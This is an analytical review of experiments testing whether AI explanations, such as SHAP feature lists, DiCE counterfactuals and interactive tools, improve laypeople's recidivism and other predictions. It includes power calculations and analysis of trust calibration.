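Suppose a model is right 69% of the time, and a hypothetical participant agrees with 75% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. The participant's accuracy is then 64%. The table shows how different explanations might affect that accuracy.

| Effect of the explanation | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
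| None | 75% | 60% | 64% |
| Makes the model more persuasive in general | 85% | 70% | 68% |
| Exposes some of the model's mistakes | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| Does both jobs well | 85% | 50% | 74% |

Making a model more persuasive whether or not it is right is an inefficient way to raise accuracy when the model is often wrong. If agreement rises equally for correct and wrong predictions, accuracy rises by only 2*m* − 1 times as much, where *m* is the share of predictions the model gets right. A ten-point rise in agreement therefore adds 3.8 points of accuracy on the recidivism task, where the model is right 69% of the time, and 6.8 points on the income task, where it is right 84% of the time.

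In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied more on an AI's predictions when these came with explanations written by a language model, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on correct ones.

People are clearly more accurate than the model only in the last row of the table, which requires an explanation that helps them recognise its mistakes. Such an explanation is hard to produce from the Broward records, because a rule such as "under 30 with three or more prior offences" repeats facts that participants can already see in the profile. The rule can teach them which facts the model weights heavily, but it adds no information about the defendant.

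*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to estimate how much an explanation could help, based on the useful information it adds to what people already use. Applying this method to two earlier experiments showed that explanations improved people's ability to spot deceptive texts. They hardly helped people judge whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, because they contained almost no useful information that people had missed.

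### What the null result can support

Alufaisan and colleagues wrote that low statistical power did not cause their result. Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. They had planned for more than 80% power to detect a "medium" effect, conventionally half a standard deviation when comparing two groups. Participants' accuracy on the recidivism task had a standard deviation of 9.24 points, so a medium effect is 4.6 points, which is most of what anyone could gain by copying the model.

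The smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect follows from the size of the groups. With 50 people in each, and assuming the same spread of scores in both, the standard error of the difference between two groups is:

9.24 × √(2/50) = 1.85 points

For an 80% chance of reaching the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error:

2.8 × 1.85 = 5.2 points

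This is almost all of the 5.5 points. The next table gives the chance of detecting smaller gains with 50 people per group and the number of people needed for an 80% chance.

| True gain in accuracy | Chance of detecting it with 50 per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 1,340 |
| 2 points | 19% | 335 |
| 3 points | 37% | 149 |
| 4 points | 58% | 84 |
| 5.5 points | 85% | 45 |

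These figures slightly overstate the experiment's ability to detect a difference, because they assume a single comparison. The researchers compared several pairs of groups and used a stricter test to allow for that. The explanation also had less room to improve accuracy than the table suggests. If the bare prediction had already raised accuracy by two points, an explanation that led people to copy the model perfectly would have added only 3.5 more, and the experiment would have missed that gain about half the time.

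So the claim about power holds only for large effects. The result is strong evidence against a rule letting laypeople find most of the model's errors, since that would have raised accuracy by well over ten points. It doesn't show whether an explanation has no effect, adds two or three points, or does slight harm. Even if two groups had been equally accurate in the experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3.7.

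Gains of that size occur elsewhere. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language led people to follow correct advice or override wrong advice in more cases, with gains of 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. An experiment with the sample of Alufaisan and colleagues would fail to detect a gain of 2.1 points about four times out of five.

### Interactive explanations and unfamiliar defendants

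Perhaps the explanations were too passive, or the test cases were too similar to the model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan examined both possibilities in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Researchers normally train and test a model on random portions of the same records, but in real use it may be applied to kinds of people who weren't in those records. Liu and colleagues imitated this by training a model only on Broward defendants aged 26 and over, then testing it on younger ones as well. They expected people to notice when the model wrongly applied patterns from the older defendants to the younger ones.

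For the COMPAS task, researchers recruited 1,296 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned them to six groups of 216. One group had no help. The other five first studied six example defendants with predictions and explanations, and answered quiz questions about which facts had raised or lowered each prediction. Two of these groups then judged new defendants without help, while the other three saw predictions and explanations on the screen as they judged. Everyone judged ten defendants aged 26 or over and ten younger ones.

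The basic explanation coloured each fact according to whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. In the interactive version, participants could also create their own counterfactual explanations by using sliders and buttons to change the defendant's age, record or other facts and seeing whether the prediction changed.

Neither version affected accuracy, which did not differ significantly among the six groups for either the older defendants (p = 0.274) or the younger ones (p = 0.430). Two other tasks in the same article help to explain this result. One used the federal pretrial records from Green and Chen's experiment. In the other, people guessed someone's profession from a short online biography, and the unfamiliar cases were the shortest texts.

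| Task and cases | People without help | Model | Model's lead | Did explained predictions raise accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward, aged 26 and over | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 points | No |
| Broward, under 26 | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 points | No |
| Pretrial, aged 25 and over | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 points | No |
| Pretrial, under 25 | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 points | No |
| Professions, longer biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 points | Yes |
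| Professions, shorter biographies | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 points | Yes, in most comparisons |

The model's help raised people's accuracy on the professions task, where its lead over them was largest. On familiar Broward cases, its lead was 5.5 points, the same as in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues.

On younger defendants, people with help came closer to matching the model's accuracy, but mainly because the model was less accurate for this group. People also found these defendants harder to predict. Age is one of the two strongest predictors of reoffending, and it varies little among people under 26, which probably made both the model and people less accurate. Participants' own understanding of young offenders did not make them significantly more accurate than the model in any group.

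This experiment is much larger than the earlier one, but the gain in precision is smaller than its size implies because each person judged only ten defendants of each kind. With ten cases, chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 15 points. A direct comparison of two groups could reliably detect a difference of about four points at best. No group saw a prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can show whether one kind of explanation worked better than another, or better than no help, but not what an explanation adds to a prediction.

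On the COMPAS task, participants were more likely to call the help useful when the explanation was interactive and let them experiment with the facts, although their predictions were no better. They were also more likely to name race and sex among the facts that had most influenced their own answers, and less likely to name the degree of the charge. Across the three tasks, people with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

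A pilot study with 15 students, on the pretrial and professions tasks, suggests why the extra effort achieved so little. Some students hardly touched the controls, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Explanations could also make people doubt the model. In the pretrial data, a violent charge made the model more likely to predict that someone would comply with the terms of release. Students who thought this was backwards questioned the prediction, but the pattern may be real, since people facing serious charges have more to lose. The explanation alone does not show whether a reader who rejects a surprising pattern is catching an error or discarding information that makes the model more accurate.

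### Explanations in other tasks

A meta-analysis combines many experiments, so it can detect effects that a single study would miss. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. Where the AI was more accurate than people, as it is on the COMPAS task, the shortfall was 0.54.

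Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to these results. That finding comes mostly from comparing experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and those experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and models. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) made a more direct comparison, using experiments that gave some participants a prediction and others the same kind of prediction with an explanation. The analysis draws on 27 articles, including the one by Alufaisan and colleagues, and this comparison involved 7,706 participants.

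Adding explanations to predictions improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Predictions and explanations together improved it by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit probably came from the predictions. Given the spread of scores on Alufaisan and colleagues' recidivism task, 0.09 standard deviations is about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Detecting a gain that small would take roughly 1,900 people in each group.

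Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poorly documented random assignment or excluding many participants after the experiment. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero.

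Explanations may work better when people also get feedback, which an average across experiments can hide. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors had collected, again comparing people using AI with the better of human and AI alone. People who saw explanations but never learned the correct answers did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. Those who saw both did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. People may need feedback to learn which kinds of explanation accompany reliable predictions.

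Evidence on combining explanations with feedback is still limited. Only 24 results came from conditions with both, and none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Alufaisan and colleagues provided both on the recidivism task, and only three of 50 people beat the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues note that noisy feedback hinders learning, and feedback about reoffending is very noisy because two defendants with identical profiles can have different outcomes. A participant who learns that a prediction was wrong can't tell whether the model reasoned badly or the defendant was an exception.

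The kind of task may matter more. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), specialists worked with an AI that marked the parts of an image behind its prediction. In a manufacturing task, these specialists had a median error rate one-fifth that of colleagues who saw predictions without the markings. A specialist can check whether something is wrong in the marked area, but someone who reads that a defendant's age and prior offences led to a prediction can confirm both facts and still not know whether the prediction will come true.

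## Do feature lists and counterfactual examples work differently?

In the main experiment comparing feature lists (feature attributions) with counterfactual examples on the Broward records, people shown feature lists predicted slightly better than people shown counterfactuals. Neither group did better than people who saw only the score. Each format also appeared to help with a different side task, such as judging how accurate the model was, but the evidence for these benefits is weak because the researchers ran many tests and few came out positive.

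### The six conditions

For *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) recruited 738 people on Mechanical Turk for a fee of $2.40. They kept the 559 who passed the attention checks and gave usable answers. Each participant rated 30 defendants' risk of committing another crime on a scale from 0 to 10.

The study's model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Its inputs were age, prior convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, type of offence and degree of charge. It ranked a person who reoffended above one who did not 68% of the time, which is comparable to COMPAS. The model did not use race or sex, but participants saw both in the profiles because judges see them.

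One group saw only the profiles, and another saw the profiles with a score. The other four groups also saw an explanation. The table shows what those four groups might have read about an invented 22-year-old with a score of 8, four prior convictions, a felony theft charge and no juvenile record.

| Condition | What the explanation might contain |
|---|---|
| Complete feature list | Higher risk: prior convictions, age, felony charge. Lower risk: no juvenile felonies, no juvenile misdemeanours, type of offence |
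| Selective feature list | Higher risk: prior convictions. Lower risk: no juvenile felonies |
| Diverse counterfactuals | The score would be low if he were 58; if he were 41 and charged with a drug offence; or if he had no prior convictions and a misdemeanour charge |
| Selective counterfactuals | The score would be low if he were 63; if he were 45 with one prior conviction; or if he had no prior convictions and a misdemeanour charge |

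The selective feature list kept only the most influential fact on each side. The selective counterfactuals could change only age, prior convictions and the degree of the charge, which the researchers chose because they matter most in the Public Safety Assessment. Any score above 5 counted as high risk, and the counterfactuals showed what would have moved a defendant across that cutoff, in either direction.

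### How SHAP divides a score among facts

The feature lists came from SHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes the difference between a defendant's score and the model's average score and divides it among the facts about that defendant, using a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model uses only age and prior convictions, and that its average score is 4.5. Someone who knew only that the defendant was 22 would expect a score of 5.5, and someone who knew only about his four prior convictions would expect 6.0. With both facts, the score is 8.0. The amount that each fact adds depends on which comes first:

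| Order | Added by age | Added by prior convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 5.5 − 4.5 = 1.0 | 8.0 − 5.5 = 2.5 |
| Prior convictions first | 8.0 − 6.0 = 2.0 | 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.0 |

In this model, a long record raises the score more for a young person than for others, so whichever fact comes second adds more. SHAP averages over all possible orders, and the results add up to the score: 4.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 8.0. With six facts there are 720 orders. If *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the facts in the set *S* are known, and *M* is the number of facts, the contribution of fact *i* is:

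Contribution of *i* = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula satisfies three conditions. First, the contributions must add up to the score. Second, a missing fact must contribute nothing. Third, a fact's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the fact adds at least as much to the score as before, regardless of which other facts are known.

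Each contribution is relative to an average, which can surprise readers. In a model that adds up points, two prior convictions will appear under "lower risk" if the average defendant has three. This may be one reason for the main complaint about the feature lists, which was that some facts seemed to be on the wrong side. One participant wondered whether a defendant would get a 5 if the two sides cancelled out. The score would equal the model's average, which need not be 5.

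### How DiCE changes a profile

The counterfactuals came from DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a program that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed to offer people several ways to obtain a different result. Their leading example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to do next. The original version looks for a set of changed profiles with the lowest value of:

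average failure to reverse the prediction + 0.5 × average distance from the real profile − diversity of the set

Each changed category, such as felony to misdemeanour, adds 1 to the distance. A changed number, such as age, adds the size of the change divided by how much that number typically varies. The diversity term keeps the program from offering nearly the same change several times. For two profiles at a distance *d*, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is 0 for identical profiles, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3.

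Mothilal and colleagues tried the program on the COMPAS dataset with a model that used race. One defendant would have received bail if he had been white, or if his charge had been a misdemeanour. Such an example can alert a reader to possible racial bias in a model. The counterfactuals in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues could not do this, because their model had no information about race.

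The original version also requires a model whose output changes smoothly, and boosted trees change in jumps. Ibrahim and colleagues described their examples as randomly generated, which matches a simpler method in the same software. According to InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random*, that method works as follows:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the defendant's profile.
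2. In each copy, pick one fact at random and replace it with a random value from the permitted range.
3. Run the model on every copy and keep those with the opposite prediction.
4. Pick a fact at random in each copy again, change it and check the predictions again. Repeat if there are still too few examples.
5. Choose the required number at random from the copies kept.

None of these steps favours changes close to the real profile. Ibrahim and colleagues allowed ages from 18 to 96, and 47% of the whole numbers in that range are 60 or above, so a young defendant's counterfactual could easily be someone over 60. The software can afterwards reduce unnecessary changes to numbers, but in the version Mothilal and colleagues described, it does this only for small changes.

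A close counterfactual can show that a prediction was borderline. If a 26-year-old would have had a low score at 27, a reader has some reason to doubt the prediction. A reader who learns only that he would have had a low score at 58 can't tell much about how close the decision was. The experiment tested randomly generated counterfactuals, so the closest possible ones might do better.

Even then, a simple confidence figure might be just as useful. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used a different task, every group, including the one without explanations, saw the AI's confidence and overall accuracy. That design can show whether DiCE's examples add anything to a confidence figure. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, gave their bare-score group only the score.

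### No explanation improved on the bare score

Ibrahim and colleagues used measures that Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had developed for experiments of this kind. The prediction score rewards answers for being close to the outcome. Let *f* be the participant's estimate as a probability, so that an answer of 7 is 0.7, and let *o* be 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. Then:

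Prediction score = average of 1 − (*f* − *o*)²

An answer of 7 earns 0.91 for someone who reoffended and 0.51 for someone who did not. Gain is the share of the distance between unaided people and the model that a group covered:

Gain = (group's score − unaided group's score) / (model's score − unaided group's score)

The model's average prediction score was 0.80. Ibrahim and colleagues' published figures imply that unaided participants scored about 0.71. The group shown the model's prediction without an explanation scored 0.76, so its gain was (0.76 − 0.71) / (0.80 − 0.71) = 0.56. Because the published scores are rounded, the same calculation gives only approximate gains for the other groups.

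| Condition | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | about 0.71 | 0 |
| Bare score | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Complete feature list | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Selective feature list | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Model alone | 0.80 | 1 |

All five groups that saw the model's score did significantly better than the unaided group and significantly worse than the model. No explanation improved performance significantly over the score alone. Feature lists had higher gains than counterfactuals, and the longer version of each had a higher gain than the shorter one.

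These differences in gain correspond to small differences in prediction score. Unaided people and the model are only 0.09 apart, so the difference between gains of 0.56 and 0.38 is less than 0.02 in score. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 93 people. Assuming that the squared error has a standard deviation of 0.25 across predictions, a rough calculation suggests that comparing two such groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.02 or more, or 0.2 in gain. The ranking of the explanations may therefore be due to chance. The experiment gives no reason to think that explanations helped, but it doesn't establish that they did harm.

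A participant who answered 5 every time would have scored 0.75, because each answer would be off by 0.5. Unaided participants scored lower than this, and those with diverse counterfactuals matched it. Both groups' answers may still have contained useful information about who was riskier, as the prediction score penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, an answer of 9 for someone who does not reoffend earns 0.19.

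### Judging the model's accuracy and fairness

An explanation could be valuable without improving predictions if it helped people recognise a poor model. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore asked participants at the end how accurate and how fair the model was, and how confident they were in their own decisions. They also measured how far each answer moved towards the model's score:

Influence = (participant's answer − average unaided answer) / (model's score − average unaided answer)

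If unaided people give a defendant 4 on average, the model gives 7 and a participant answers 6, the influence is (6 − 4)/(7 − 4), or 2/3. A value of 0 means the participant ignored the model, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers left out cases where the model and the unaided average were almost equal, because dividing by a tiny number would give meaningless results.

Each participant saw a different set of 30 defendants, so the model was more accurate for some participants than for others. The researchers could therefore check whether participants' opinions and behaviour varied with the model's accuracy on the cases they saw.

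| Relationship tested in each of the five groups | Groups with a significant result |
|---|---|
| Confidence in own decisions and own performance | None |
| Rating of the model's accuracy and its real accuracy | Diverse counterfactuals |
| Influence of the model and its real accuracy | All five |
| Rating of the model's fairness and its real fairness | Complete feature list |
| Influence of the model and its real fairness | None |

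The only relationship found in every group was that people followed the model more when it was more accurate. This also happened when people saw only the score, so it did not depend on an explanation. It may not show that people judged the model well, because they may follow a score more readily when an obvious profile supports it, and the model is usually right about such defendants. The analysis excluded the 17% of participants who, on average, moved away from the model's score or went beyond it.

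By contrast, the positive results for diverse counterfactuals and complete feature lists each appeared in only one of the five groups. With five independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect, the chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A common correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01, but the researchers reported only that the p-values were below 0.05.

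The fairness result has further weaknesses. Ibrahim and colleagues defined the model's real fairness as the difference between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants among the participant's 30 cases. Each rate would usually be based on fewer than ten non-reoffenders, so one extra false positive could change it by more than ten percentage points. Participants rated the model without learning whether the defendants had reoffended, so they could not have counted its mistakes. The analysis also covered only the 72% of participants for whom the model's false positive rate was at least as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

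Diverse counterfactuals also seemed to help when the model wrongly rated someone as high or low risk. In these cases, people who saw them made better predictions than people who saw only the score, and no other explanation had this effect. The examples may have helped people identify the model's errors, which would be an important benefit, or they may have made people follow the model less, whether it was right or wrong.

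Suppose unaided people would give a defendant 4, and the model gives 7. People shown only the model's score answer 6, while people also shown counterfactuals trust the model less and answer 5. The counterfactual group then scores better if the defendant does not reoffend (0.75 against 0.64) and worse if the defendant does (0.75 against 0.84). If the model is right in 65% of such cases, following it less lowers the average score by 0.02, even though it helps whenever the model is wrong. In the actual experiment, the group shown diverse counterfactuals also did better than the score-only group on the model's errors but had a lower overall gain. Better results on those errors would show that people had recognised them only if people did no worse when the model was right.

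Participants generally liked the explanations more than their results justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated usefulness at 3.21 on average, though selective counterfactuals received only 2.85. People who found the explanations more useful did not predict better in any group, and they felt better able to explain their own decisions only in the group with selective feature lists. Among people with diverse counterfactuals, those who followed the model more thought they should be held more accountable if a decision went wrong. This last result (p < 0.003) would remain significant after a correction for five tests, but it concerns responsibility, not how well people predicted.

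### Lower scores for Black defendants

To see how participants departed from the model, Ibrahim and colleagues subtracted its score from each participant's answer. This is the deviation, and a negative value means that the participant considered the defendant less risky than the model did. They then compared the averages for the two races:

Deviation disparity = average deviation for Black defendants − average deviation for white defendants

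In all five groups, participants lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was smallest when participants saw only the score, at 0.15 points on the 10-point scale, and largest with diverse counterfactuals, at 0.59. Green and Chen found the opposite in *Disparate Interactions*, where participants were more likely to go above the score for Black defendants.

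Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that participants had heard about racial bias in algorithms and tried to correct for it. In response to an optional question, one participant wrote that they had assumed the algorithm would be racist and so reduced its scores for African Americans. Fewer than half of the participants answered that question, so it is unclear how many others did the same.

Participants could also have produced this pattern without considering race. Because new arrests were more common among Black defendants in ProPublica's data (51% against 39%), a well-calibrated model gives them scores about 1.2 points higher on average. If participants moved every score halfway towards 5, they would halve that difference and produce a deviation disparity of about 0.6, in the same direction as the one observed. If counterfactuals made participants follow the model less, that alone would increase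 the disparity.

The influence measure is less open to this problem because it accounts for what unaided people thought of the same defendants. It showed no significant difference between the races, whether the model's score was above or below the unaided average. None of the explanations significantly reduced the gap between Black and white defendants in participants' own false positive rates. The lower scores therefore don't show that explanations made people's predictions fairer.

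### Why participants found counterfactuals irrelevant

Participants complained more, and more specifically, about counterfactuals than about feature lists. One said that the examples showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another stopped reading them because of extreme age differences and "really high numbers of other convictions or weird crimes". The random method could easily produce such profiles, especially for low-risk defendants, because their counterfactuals had to make them look more dangerous.

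Some of the dissatisfaction probably comes from using counterfactual examples for a different purpose. Rejected loan applicants may benefit from learning that a higher income would have changed the result, because they can try to earn more. But someone predicting whether a defendant will reoffend needs to know about the defendant as he is, not as he would be if he were older. The title of *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* expresses the same objection.

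Selective counterfactuals drew criticism for emphasising age, even though participants often named age as an important factor themselves. Limiting the changes to three facts may have caused this emphasis. If a young defendant has no prior convictions and faces only a misdemeanour charge, making him older is the only remaining change likely to lower his score.

Other participants used the examples, though not always correctly. One lowered the prediction when a defendant was close to the "cutoff age" in a counterfactual. But that age was chosen at random, so it was not necessarily the age at which the model's prediction changes. If the prediction changes at 31 and the example shows a 58-year-old, the reader may think that a 30-year-old defendant is far from the cutoff.

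Feature lists sometimes served as reminders. One participant kept forgetting to consider age and found it helpful when the list mentioned it. Such reminders could help people use the profile more consistently, but the group with complete lists still did no better than the group with only the score. Ibrahim and colleagues propose combining feature lists with counterfactual examples, since each seemed to help with something different. The combination would need its own test because those separate benefits are uncertain.

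### A question that did not match the data

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (2023) asked participants, "How likely is this person to commit another crime before trial?" The period before trial usually lasts months, but the code published with the paper uses ProPublica's two-year file, so the study scored their answers against arrests over two years.

In the federal records that Green and Chen used, 15% of released defendants had a new arrest before trial, whereas about 45% of the Broward defendants had one within two years. A participant who knows that arrests before trial are uncommon might answer 2 for everyone. If 15% of defendants are arrested before trial, those answers earn a prediction score of 0.87. With a two-year arrest rate of 45%, they score 0.69, which is below the 0.75 for answering 5 every time.

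Part of the 0.56 gain from seeing the model's score may therefore have come from this mismatch rather than from better judgment of individual defendants. The model was trained on two-year outcomes, so its scores gave participants a better idea of how common the recorded outcome was. Participants who saw only the profile and took the question literally did not have this information.

The comparison between explanations is less affected, because every group answered the same question and was scored the same way. But a participant who thought the model's scores were too high for the period before trial could have been right and still lost points for lowering them. The findings about overruling the model are therefore harder to interpret than the ranking of the gains.

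### The effect of wording

Feature lists and counterfactuals differ in reading time as well as content, because a short list of facts is quicker to read than three alternative profiles. They may also differ in how authoritative they sound. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) varied the tone of an AI-generated explanation without changing its content. In one of their experiments, 215 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the chance that defendants would reoffend within two years, using profiles with details such as age, gender, offence and prior convictions.

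Participants first judged the defendants without help. They then judged the same defendants with an AI-generated risk score and a reason for it in a neutral tone. Finally, they saw the same score and reason in a formal, authoritative, humorous or casual tone, while a comparison group saw the neutral version again. The comparison group was needed to show how much answers would change just from judging the same people three times.

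In this task, the effect of tone depended on participants' characteristics, such as age and personality. Across the researchers' three experiments, which also covered film recommendations and controversial topics, older people were more susceptible to tone. The groups in the reoffending experiment had only 35 to 59 people each, so the findings about particular kinds of people are tentative. The researchers measured changes in predictions and confidence, so we can't tell from these measures whether the new predictions were more accurate. If tone alone can alter some people's answers, a comparison between two explanation formats needs to keep style and length as similar as possible. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison did not, so even a clear difference between their formats could have come from the presentation as well as the kind of information.

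## Do explanations help people judge when to trust a score?

Explanations should help people follow a model's prediction when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people trust every prediction more, or every prediction less, doesn't help them do this. In the main experiments on this question, lists showing what each fact contributed to a prediction helped more than other formats when people predicted recidivism. On a less familiar task, many formats had no detectable benefit. It is unclear whether familiarity explains this difference, and many participants in such experiments may barely read the explanations.

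### Three meanings of trust

Researchers use "trust" to mean what people say about a model, how often they follow it, or whether they follow it more often when it is right. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, some questionnaires on stated trust contain only one statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation".

In an invented example, Ann and Bea each judge ten defendants with help from a model that is right about six and wrong about four.

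| | Ann | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Predictions followed | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Right predictions followed | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 0.5 × 4 = 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Correct answers | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Only Bea has calibrated trust, although Ann follows the model just as often and would report more trust in it on a questionnaire. Ann follows half of the model's right predictions and half of its wrong ones, so she does no better than chance at deciding when to rely on it. Researchers would say she shows both overtrust (following wrong predictions) and undertrust (rejecting right ones).

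Even comparing how often people agree with right and wrong predictions can mislead. In Tan and colleagues' analysis of Broward defendants, the majority vote of people who had never seen a COMPAS score matched 75% of its right predictions and 54% of its wrong ones. This gap arises because the same defendants are easy for both people and COMPAS to judge correctly, but it could be mistaken for calibrated trust. To measure the effect of a prediction, researchers need either a comparison group that doesn't see it or each participant's own answer before seeing it.

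### Four kinds of explanation on two tasks

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had participants judge 32 cases. In each, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then gave a final answer. On one task, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. On the other, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the recidivism task than the forest task.

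Each experiment had one group that saw no explanations and four that each saw a different kind. Feature importance ranks the facts by how much they affect the model's predictions overall, and feature contribution shows how much each fact contributed to a particular prediction. The other two kinds were counterfactuals and similar cases from the records, which Wang and Yin call nearest neighbours.

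Wang and Yin argued that a good explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, make them aware of its uncertainty and help them calibrate their trust. They tested understanding with factual questions. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes these questions as covering what the model would predict for a given profile, which fact influenced the model most or least, and how changing a fact would affect its prediction. The 32 cases included both confident and unconfident predictions, so the researchers could check whether people responded to the difference.

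On the recidivism task, feature contribution met more of the three aims than the other explanation formats. Counterfactuals, which some researchers favour because people often explain decisions that way, did not seem to help people calibrate their trust. On the forest task, many formats met none of the aims.

Wang and Yin's extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), reports three experiments and covers both a simpler and a more complex model. Feature contribution still met more of the aims on the familiar task when the model was complex, even though explaining a complex model usually requires an approximation, which might have made the explanation less useful.

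The advantage of feature contribution over counterfactuals matches the ranking in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, although the differences there were small enough to be due to chance. This agreement makes the ranking more credible. But testing four formats against three aims on two tasks gives at least 24 comparisons, and at the 5% level about one would be positive by chance alone.

The failures on the forest task should also be interpreted with caution. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 112 people, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more. For the recidivism task, which had about 156 people per group, the minimum was 0.32. Haag's meta-analysis found an average effect of explanations on performance of 0.09. A format that "met none of the aims" may therefore still have helped slightly with any of them.

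### Does it help to know the subject?

Wang and Yin concluded that the effects of explanations depend heavily on how much people know about a task. Chen, Feng and colleagues offer a theory of why this might be. Software produces an explanation from the model and the case in question, so readers can learn from it how the model works. They can't tell from the explanation alone where the model is wrong, because that depends on how defendants really behave. To suspect a mistake, readers need their own beliefs about the task, which Chen and colleagues call intuitions.

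Their example for recidivism is the belief that older people tend not to reoffend. A reader with this belief who learns that a man's age of 60 raised his predicted risk has some reason to doubt the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about forests can't tell whether a high elevation should count for or against spruce, so the explanation doesn't help them judge whether the prediction is likely to be right.

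Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated AI output, which let them control the intuitions participants could use. People agreed with the AI more often both when they had no intuitions to draw on and when an explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers acknowledge that these results support the theory without directly testing its main claims.

When a model uses factors such as age and criminal record the way people expect, their agreement with its explanation is a poor guide to whether its prediction is right. If a model predicts that a 22-year-old with four prior convictions will reoffend, and the explanation lists his age and record, most readers will find this sensible, even if he is never arrested again. Intuition can help people spot a model that treats older defendants as higher risk, but the models in these experiments rarely make such mistakes. Most of their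 errors involve defendants who did not do what people with similar profiles usually do.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) identifies a related weakness of explanations that list the facts behind a single prediction. They may give the same kind of sensible rationale for an uncertain prediction as for a confident one. For example, "higher risk: age, prior convictions" can be true of a defendant with a predicted risk of 52% and of one with 85%.

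A confidence figure would distinguish these two defendants, but it is most useful to people who have other information. If a well-calibrated model gives a 55% chance of reoffending, "yes" is still the better guess for someone with no view of their own. Someone who has information the model lacks can treat the low confidence as a reason to rely on that information instead. Participants in COMPAS experiments rarely have any, because they see only the profile.

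The theory makes Wang and Yin's account plausible, but their comparison can't confirm it because they did not vary knowledge within a task. Recidivism and forest cover also differ in the facts shown, the patterns in the data and the mistakes the model makes, and any of these could change how well an explanation works. The pilot study measured how much people felt they knew, which may differ from how much they actually knew. Among the former jurors whom Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied, those who felt very confident about a bail decision were right only three percentage points more often. Researchers could test the account more directly by teaching half of the participants about forests before giving everyone the same explanations.

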